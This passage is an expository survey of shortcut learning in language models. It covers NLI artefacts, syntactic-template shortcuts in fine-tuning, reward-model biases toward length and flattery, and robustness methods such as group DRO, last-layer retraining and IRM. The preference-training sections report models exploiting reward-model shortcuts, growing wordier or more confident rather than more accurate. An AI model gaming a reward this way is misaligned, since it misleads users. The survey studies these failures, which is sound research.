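The models do not seem to need the known clues. On complete sentences without them, every model scored between 93% and 98%. The gap between easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and hard items, which it gets wrong, has also narrowed. On MultiNLI, the open model OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of about 6 points. The gap was more than 23 points for the best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018, though the two studies used different classifiers to sort the items.

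The new pairs are imperfect evidence. A single volunteer checked most of them, and they proved easier than MultiNLI. The pairs meant to be free of clues may still contain some, because language models leave their own artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict the labels of model-written pairs from the hypothesis alone, and that classifiers trained on one model's pairs worked much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI.

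Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also did not test models on examples where word overlap conflicts with meaning, like those in HANS. They mention that some of the commercially hosted models may still be using overlap as a clue on MultiNLI.

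## Sentence patterns and answer length: shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

Developers now fine-tune language models mainly to follow instructions and to give answers that people like. This training can teach shortcuts too. A model may learn to guess the kind of answer needed from a prompt's sentence structure, and so miss the prompt's meaning. It may also learn that long answers tend to win approval, regardless of content.

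### Facts taught in fixed sentence patterns

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs across a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Homer buried?" both follow the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most training questions with this template are about geography, the template predicts the subject area. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the template always predicted the subject area, to test whether models come to rely on such a link.

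Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used facts derived from Wikipedia, each pairing a subject with an object, such as Paris with France. There were 17 kinds of fact, including the country that a place belongs to and the genre of a creative work, and each kind had its own single template. The 21,606 training examples covered 10,225 subjects. The models learned to complete each sentence with the right object.

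The sentences left the relation between subject and object unnamed so that words such as "located" would not give away the topic. For countries, a typical prompt would be "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the right completion would be "France".

The test used five variants of each prompt. The paper illustrates them with a simpler question than those in the dataset:

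| Variant | Illustration | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | same | same |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | same | same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | same | altered |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | same | lost |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | different | same |

In the in-domain test, each subject appeared in the template used for its kind of fact during training. In the cross-domain test, it appeared in a template from another kind of fact. For example, Paris might appear in the template for genres, but "France" still counted as the only correct answer. The table gives in-domain and then cross-domain accuracy for the OLMo-2 versions that were already instruction-tuned.

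| Variant | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Changing the template lowered each model's score on the exact prompts by at least 40 percentage points, and the largest model's score fell the most. Scores for the versions without instruction training fell by about as much. Larger models did better on in-domain paraphrases, which suggests that they could find more of the facts without the familiar template.

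The models answered in-domain antonym prompts as if the wording had not changed, scoring 0.90 to 0.93. Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that syntax can override meaning, but the antonyms don't clearly change the correct answer. The country prompt describes the subject as "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the object, and lacking a detachment is close to having an association. Even a prompt that clearly meant Paris was not connected to something would have no single right completion. The scores therefore show that the models were insensitive to these words, but not that they gave wrong answers.

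The results for disfluent prompts limit how much the template alone can explain. These prompts, made of random words with the right parts of speech, produced the right object at most 24% of the time in-domain, no better than cross-domain. The paper opens with a model that still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such successes were uncommon in the experiment. For countries, the antonym prompt keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the exact prompt, while the disfluent one keeps only "to", so the models may have recognised the template together with its small grammatical words.

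It is also debatable whether the cross-domain answers were mistakes. Because the wording was neutral, the sentence pattern was the only clue to which fact was expected. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the 7B model wrote "province", when the expected answer was "Spain". In training, that pattern had been used for facts about what sort of thing the subject was, so "province" was a reasonable reply. The experiment shows clearly that fine-tuning can turn a sentence pattern into a signal for a kind of answer. It is less certain whether the model would still follow that signal if the question were worded plainly.

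The training data also contained no counterexamples, so most of the cross-domain test lay outside the training support.

### Could the models have memorised the pairs?

A model that had stored the pair Paris and France would answer "France" in any sentence that mentioned Paris, so memorisation could explain the high antonym scores. But it can't explain why accuracy fell so far when only the template changed, or why the disfluent prompts failed. Memorised pairs, or knowledge from OLMo-2's pretraining on trillions of words of text, may explain some of the answers that stayed right cross-domain.

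Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same shortcut in models that they had not fine-tuned themselves. They used parts of FlanV2, an instruction dataset whose makers inserted examples into fixed prompt templates. One part asks for the sentiment of a tweet and another is natural language inference, with pairs from SNLI. OLMo-2-7B had trained on both. Whether GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick had done so is unknown. These are the scores in-domain and then cross-domain:

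| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, antonym | Inference, synonym | Inference, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o lost accuracy in all four columns, but this doesn't establish that they relied on syntax. By the paper's own criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also score well in-domain when the template is intact but the meaning is broken. On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with disfluent prompts, which fits reliance on particular words better than reliance on syntax. GPT-4o's inference scores are also odd, since it scored twice as high with antonyms in the instruction (0.89) as with synonyms (0.44).

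Llama-4-Maverick's scores on natural language inference barely changed from one domain to the other, and the paper presents this as a sign of memorised examples. That is possible because SNLI has been public since 2015, but the scores would be just as steady if the model worked out the task from the two sentences and the list of permitted labels.

The way the researchers sorted the prompts is a more serious problem. They could not know which templates a model had seen with which examples, so they called a prompt in-domain if the model answered its exact version correctly and cross-domain if it did not. They left out examples a model got right under every template. Suppose a model's answers on difficult tweets vary with the wording for no systematic reason. A synonym prompt is a near copy of the exact prompt, so the model will usually repeat its answer. Accuracy on synonym prompts will then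 be high in the in-domain group, which was selected for right answers, and low in the cross-domain group, even if the model has learned no link between templates and tasks.

The samples may also have been very small, since Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on the four tweet variants are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. The fine-tuning experiment, where the researchers controlled the training data, is much stronger evidence than this follow-up. Neither included models that reason at length before answering.

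Shaib and colleagues also report that the association between syntax and subject area can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Three fine-tuning methods compared

A shortcut rarely works for every example in real training data, and developers fine-tune models in more than one way. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on training sets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious pattern.

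Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer word by word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let π₀(a) be the probability before fine-tuning. With a⁺ for the better answer and a⁻ for the worse one, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)) ] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

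and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It takes single answers marked good or bad and weighs them with a curve based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses.

Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine training sets covering three kinds of task: arithmetic word problems, questions about a passage, and instructions with constraints on wording. In one set, the good answers about a passage always contained a date, whether or not the question called for one. In another, the arithmetic answers all lay between 1 and 5. The researchers then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in per cent, with 10% and then 90% spurious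 examples.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain set words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passage: good answers contain set words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passage: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
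| Passage: answer never near the beginning | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passage: good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two instruction tasks, SFT and KTO scored below 1% at both levels and DPO scored between 4% and 13%. These scores are too low to show much about robustness.

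Of the 27 combinations of nine tasks and three methods, only four lost more than five points, and three of those used SFT. The biggest loss came from training a model to reply "no answer" nine times out of ten, which presumably led it to give that reply to questions that did have an answer. The 70B model was no more robust than the others on this task, scoring 7.0% after SFT.

Most of the patterns that did not lower accuracy were habits of wording, such as adding a date or the word "number", which can leave the answer correct. Accuracy does not measure how often the models added such words, so a steady score doesn't show that a model ignored the pattern.

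Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in arithmetic, while SFT does better on questions about a passage. The methods differ greatly in accuracy, but they already did with 10% spurious examples, and the paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning. SFT also made three passes through the data instead of one, with a learning rate four to seven times as high. It may simply have changed the models more, improving their answers about passages and worsening their arithmetic. The change in accuracy as the share of spurious examples rises from 10% to 90% is a better test of robustness, and SFT's accuracy in arithmetic went up.

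### How preference data teach a taste for length

Another common way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with a separate reward model that scores answers. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model can therefore learn any shortcut in the reward model.

People supply the data by choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

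P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any property more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones helps predict those choices, so answers with that property get higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only this feature would fit these choices best by scoring the list ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 higher. When only one answer used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which gives a difference of 0.18. Similarly, if people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a model that used only length would fit best by scoring it 0.41 higher.

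Some of that bonus may be deserved, because longer answers are often more complete. But a preference for completeness and a preference for length would lead to many of the same choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it there is. The data alone may not reveal which properties people cared about.

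Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one property: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five properties, human judges were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the property (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

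*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which a person had preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. The models agreed with the person in only 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The selection exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some people will have picked the shorter answer carelessly and a good reward model should disagree with them. As with the non-entailed half of HANS, the score is also hard to interpret without results from the opposite case, here pairs in which the person preferred the longer answer, because a reward model that always favoured short answers would score 100%.

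Reward models can also make the opposite error and penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems, and on versions of the correct solutions lengthened from about 170 words to 480 without changing the result. An older model chose the correct solution much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid a preference for length, chose it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution. A reward model can evidently favour length on some prompts and penalise it on others, because the scores of one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length on a broader set of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model.

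Penalising length during training can also shift the problem to another property of the answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted points in proportion to the length of each answer. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed confidence or accuracy. The reward model presumably also gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone, and once length no longer raised the score, training pushed the model towards confidence.

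Language models also serve as judges of other models' answers, and a later section covers how far newer judges still prefer length.

### Which of two equally predictive features does a model learn?

If two features agree in every training example, as the two arithmetic rules in the previous section did, the data can't determine which one a model learns. That depends on the model and the training method.

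In many experiments, researchers have fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two categories that more than one such feature could distinguish. In one experiment, the first category contained only Spanish passages with computer code, and the second contained only English prose, so the model could have learned to detect either code or language. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and on English passages with code, it sorted them by language.

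They ran 663 pairings of 37 features, among them emotional tone, jargon, flattery and capital letters. They trained the model on each pairing twice, reversing which values went together the second time. For features A and B, let D(A, B) be the model's average log-odds in favour of A's answer over the test passages where the two disagree. The results roughly followed

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B,

where s is a single number for each feature, called its feature strength. It works like a chess rating, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' numbers. With invented strengths of 6 for language and 2 for code, the predicted log-odds would be 4, which is a probability of 98% for language.

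This simple rule correctly predicted the winner for 92.4% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when they estimated the strengths. Language and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. False statements, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. If flattering answers in a training set also had a distinctive style, this model would probably learn the style.

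A feature's strength correlated closely (rank correlation 0.85) with how much it changed the model's internal activations at the point where the model gives its answer. This fits the simplicity bias described in the previous section, if a large change in activations makes a feature easy to use. But this is only a correlation, and the researchers could not identify what makes a feature strong in fine-tuning.

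In smaller tests, reward models and models trained with DPO largely followed the same ranking, so the results are relevant to preference data, although answer length was not one of the 37 features. An AI system carried out most of the experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so the general ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

A feature's strength depends partly on how it is paired with other features. When confident passages were cheerful and hesitant ones were sad, the model learned to sort by mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned to sort by confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

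To make a model rely on the weaker feature, a developer can name that feature in the prompt during fine-tuning or add counterexamples. Both usually moved the model towards it. The effect of counterexamples depended on their number rather than their share of the data, whereas the statistical skew calculated in the previous section depends on the share. When the researchers added one of the two conflicting kinds of passage in full, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, the model also handled the other kind correctly in 69% of pairings. It generally failed when the stronger feature's lead was more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of the failures involved features such as lying.

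## Training methods meant to remove shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. BERT scored perfectly on HANS after training on 15,000 more counterexamples, but those examples could have taught it the missing grammar, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Several training methods instead use data the developer already has and change how much each example or feature counts. If such a method greatly improves accuracy on examples that contradict a shortcut, a lack of data was not the main problem. If it does so without changing the network's internal features, the model had already learned the core feature.

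### Minimising the loss of the worst group

With θ for a model's parameters and n for the number of training examples, the ERM objective is

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

It needs only inputs and labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also needs the examples sorted into groups, usually by label and spurious feature together. It minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

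minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest one. If the worst-group loss is low, the overall loss therefore stays low however the groups' proportions change. However, the developer must know the shortcut in advance and label every training example with its group, although test examples don't need group labels.

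*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to BERT on MultiNLI. The six groups combined the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word, one of the annotation artefacts described earlier. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by e raised to the power of a small constant times the group's loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these weights. If the constant is 0.1, a group with a loss of 2.0 gains about 20% in weight relative to one with a loss of 0.2.

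Group DRO made almost no difference at first. When training continued until BERT fitted nearly every training example, worst-group test accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. Training loss was close to zero even for the worst group, so group DRO had little left to reduce. BERT had fitted the rare training examples but did not generalise well to new examples of the same kind. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ERM. Average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

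Showing BERT each group equally often did not improve its accuracy on the worst group. When every method had the same hyperparameter search, this approach reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. Fixed weights based on group size do not reflect how hard each group is to fit, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that they overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

### Retraining only the last layer

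Group DRO adjusts the whole network, so its success could come from better features or from better use of the existing ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

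1. Train the whole network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out data with group labels, keep every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these balanced examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

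The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The CivilComments groups combine the label with a mention of one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". Just Train Twice, an earlier method, uses one network to find training examples that probably contradict the shortcut, then gives those examples more weight when training a second network.

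| Method | Group labels needed | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 82.8 | 65.9 | 92.1 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | held-out data, for choosing settings | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | training and held-out data | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | held-out data, for settings and the last layer | 82.1 | 74.7 | 87.2 | 70.1 |

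Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 8.8 points, about three quarters of group DRO's 11.8-point gain. On CivilComments, it raised accuracy slightly more than group DRO did. Most of the improvement therefore needed no new features, which supports the claim that BERT's main problem was how its last layer weighted the features it already had. The three special methods all reach close to 70% on CivilComments, and the remaining errors may come from comments that are hard to judge or from features that BERT lacks.

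Experiments on images show the same thing more directly. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A network trained by ERM had 73.8% accuracy on its worst group, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. When the background had matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. The network could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its answer. Its score for each class was also roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, much as in the two-feature linear classifier described earlier.

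That network had first trained on a large general image collection, which may have supplied the bird features. In a test without such pretraining, each image had a simple digit above a harder picture, and the digit always matched the label. The networks relied on the digit so completely that they got every image in their worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a garment, but it was much less accurate at telling cars from trucks. A perfect shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning a core feature that is far harder than the shortcut.

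In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and examined why it works. They concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Shortcuts that nobody has listed are another problem. For example, defining groups by negation does little to stop BERT from using word overlap.

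### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not require the developer to name the shortcut. It needs to know only which environment each training example came from. If Φ is a representation of the input, w a classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each training environment separately.

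Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with two numerical features. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

The variance of X₁ is also σ². The best linear prediction from both features is

(1 · X₁ + σ² · X₂) / (σ² + 1).

The coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where σ² is 20. No single classifier on both features is optimal in both environments, so the constraint rules out this representation. It also rules out X₂ alone, whose best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. With X₁ alone the best coefficient is 1 in both, so IRM keeps X₁ and drops X₂.

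Minimising the worst environment's loss would not find this solution. Arjovsky and colleagues show that doing so amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favours a large coefficient on X₂. Group DRO can remove a shortcut when one of its groups contains only examples where the shortcut fails, but not when the groups are environments in which the shortcut usually works.

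The exact constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version treats Φ as the complete predictor and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A predictor based on X₂ would need a different scale in each environment, so it always incurs some penalty. The constant λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

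Invariance across the training environments does not guarantee good predictions elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues give a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another. They also point out that a predictor that is invariant over the full distributions may not be invariant in finite samples from them. A shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment also looks invariant. Environment labels are often missing. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns to assign examples to environments, assuming that the real training environments are mixtures of a few basic ones.

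### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for generalising to an unseen environment, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks and tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and group DRO with environments as groups, on seven image datasets. They trained networks on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each environment. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

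They also compared choosing the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, on a training environment left out entirely, and on data from the test environment. The third method is unavailable in practice and serves only as a reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Settings chosen on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Group DRO, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
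|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also exceeded the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images, and careful tuning.

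These results are consistent with the gains on MultiNLI. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven datasets, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label, as when a network trained on photographs is tested on cartoons. This is covariate shift, where ERM has no disadvantage if it has enough data, according to the theory described earlier. Group DRO also had less information than in the MultiNLI experiments, because examples were labelled by environment but not by whether they contradicted a shortcut.

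Only the coloured digits have a shortcut that reverses at test time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) clearly beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on them, but only when the researchers chose IRM's settings using the test environment. When colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, choosing settings by accuracy there can favour models that rely on colour, which the training method is meant to prevent.

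Two replies to DomainBed tried to explain why the special methods gained so little over ERM. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove a bound on error in unseen environments that depends on the model's complexity. They conjecture that every method's success depends on how it trades complexity against training error, and they recommend ERM with a complexity penalty whose strength is chosen on a left-out training environment. In DomainBed, choosing settings this way lowered ERM's average accuracy, mostly because accuracy fell on the coloured digits.

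*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests instead that the added penalties raise training error, which harms accuracy everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models with the lowest possible training error. This makes sense when the core feature fully determines the answer. When it does not, as with the unreliable wording in the review example, avoiding the shortcut raises training error, so this method would exclude the invariant rule.

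### Larger steps in training

A newer proposal is to train with a high learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent), which needs no special objective and no group labels during training. Barsbey and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained this way rely more on core features. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dimmer left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches the label in all but 2.5% of the training images. At higher learning rates, networks were more accurate on test images where the bright digit no longer predicted the label, and their internal activations responded more to the dim digit. The pattern held across several network designs and datasets.

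Barsbey and colleagues link the effect to confident mistakes on training examples that contradict the shortcut. This fits the earlier account of statistical skew, because a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss and so may keep training the network to use the core feature. However, these datasets all consist of images or synthetic data, and none contains text.

It is also uncertain how far the other results apply to current generative models. Researchers used BERT to assign one of two or three labels, so they could list the groups and refit a small last layer. A model that writes open-ended answers has no short list of labels, so a developer would first have to define the groups. Its last layer is also larger, because it produces a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

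### Shifts in variables the text does not reveal

Reweighting examples by their features can't help if the relevant variable is missing from the model's input. Suppose a model judges whether comments are hostile. It errs on 10% of sincere comments and 50% of jokes, and nothing in the text shows which comments are jokes. If jokes make up 10% of comments on the original site, the model's error rate there is 14%. On a new site where half the comments are jokes, its error rate is 30%. The distribution of texts is the same on both sites, so importance weights computed from the text are all 1, and the predicted error rate for the new site is still 14%.

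Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a general bound on this kind of mistake. Let X be the text, Z the variables outside it, and h(X) the model's internal representation of the text, which may have lost some information. They assume that, once Z counts as part of the input, the shift is a covariate shift with overlapping support. Let L be the true test loss and L_short the estimate adjusted using h(X) alone. Then

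(L_short − L)² ≤ ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · σ² · ν²

where

- σ² is the average squared error in predicting an example's loss from h(X);
- ν² is the average squared importance weight computed from h(X);
- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain;
- C_D² is the proportional rise in the average squared weight once the weights take account of the omitted variables;
- ρ is the correlation between the resulting changes in predicted loss and in weight.

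In the example, knowing whether a comment is a joke changes its predicted error from 14% to 10% if it is sincere or 50% if it is a joke. The standard deviation of that change is C_Y · σ = 0.12. The correct weights are 0.56 for sincere comments and 5 for jokes, which makes C_D · ν = 1.33. Because the weight rises where the predicted error does, ρ is 1. The product of these three factors is 0.16, the full difference between 14% and 30%. If the omitted variable affected only the loss or only the weights, one of the factors would be zero and there would be no bias.

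A developer can calculate σ and ν from the data, but ρ, C_Y and C_D depend on the missing variables. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible range for these three terms by hiding known variables and measuring the effect. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary estimate plus ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν, and a developer can also train a model to minimise that sum.

The researchers trained only linear models this way, on counts or scores for categories of words. In one test, they trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products. They generated the labels from ten known features, then withheld some of those features from the model. The method's advantage over ordinary adjustment grew with the strength of the withheld features. With real labels, assuming some omitted influence raised accuracy, but assuming too much lowered it again. The best value of ρ ·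 C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for ratings of how positive a sentence is, where the writers' intentions differed between the two datasets, and only about 0.06 for hate speech on two social media sites.

Lin and colleagues also evaluated GPT-4.1, without retraining it, on competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. Ordinary adjustment overestimated its performance on the altered problems, especially when the alteration changed the solution method rather than only surface details. The bound could account for the gap if the omitted variables were strong enough. But the researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training and not the altered ones. If having seen a problem affects accuracy, it is an omitted variable with one value for all the original problems and another for all the altered ones, which violates the bound's overlap assumption.

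### Why no method works against every shift

All of these methods rely on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and Zhao gives a short proof that some such assumption is necessary. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in training but make up a share q of the test data. Take two rules for a yes-or-no label that agree outside A and disagree on every input in A. Both rules produce the same training data, so a training method must produce the same model in both cases. Each answer that model gives on A is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its error rates on A under the two rules add up to 100%. Its overall test error is therefore at least q/2 under at least one of the rules. If 40% of the test inputs are of a kind never seen in training, no method can guarantee an error below 20% without such an assumption.

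Full overlap does not help if concept shift is unlimited, since it could reverse every label in the test data.

A bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao presents, separates the two problems. For a classifier h, drawn from some class of classifiers,

test error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + d/2 + λ*

The term d measures how much the inputs differ between the two distributions. Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Estimating d requires no labels for the test inputs. The term λ* is the lowest total error on the two distributions that any one classifier in the class can achieve. Some methods train a network to represent both sets of inputs alike, which reduces d but can't reduce λ* if the two distributions need different rules. Zhao adds that this training can raise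 λ* by removing information that the classifier needs.

Group DRO is therefore a reasonable choice if the test data are a new mixture of known groups, and IRM is reasonable if some relation holds in every environment and the training environments differ enough to reveal it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test such assumptions in advance. Zhao describes a more cautious approach, in which a learning algorithm receives unlabelled test inputs with its training data and may reject them as too different instead of producing a model. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a covariate shift, but not whether the right answers have changed.

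## Mathematics problems and ciphers: familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms

A covariate shift can be as small as a new set of numbers in a school mathematics problem. The method stays the same, so a model that has learned it should solve the new version about as easily as the old one, while a model that relies on resemblance to problems in its training data may do worse. Researchers have tested this with word problems and simple ciphers, and more recently with everyday questions in which an obvious cue suggests the wrong answer.

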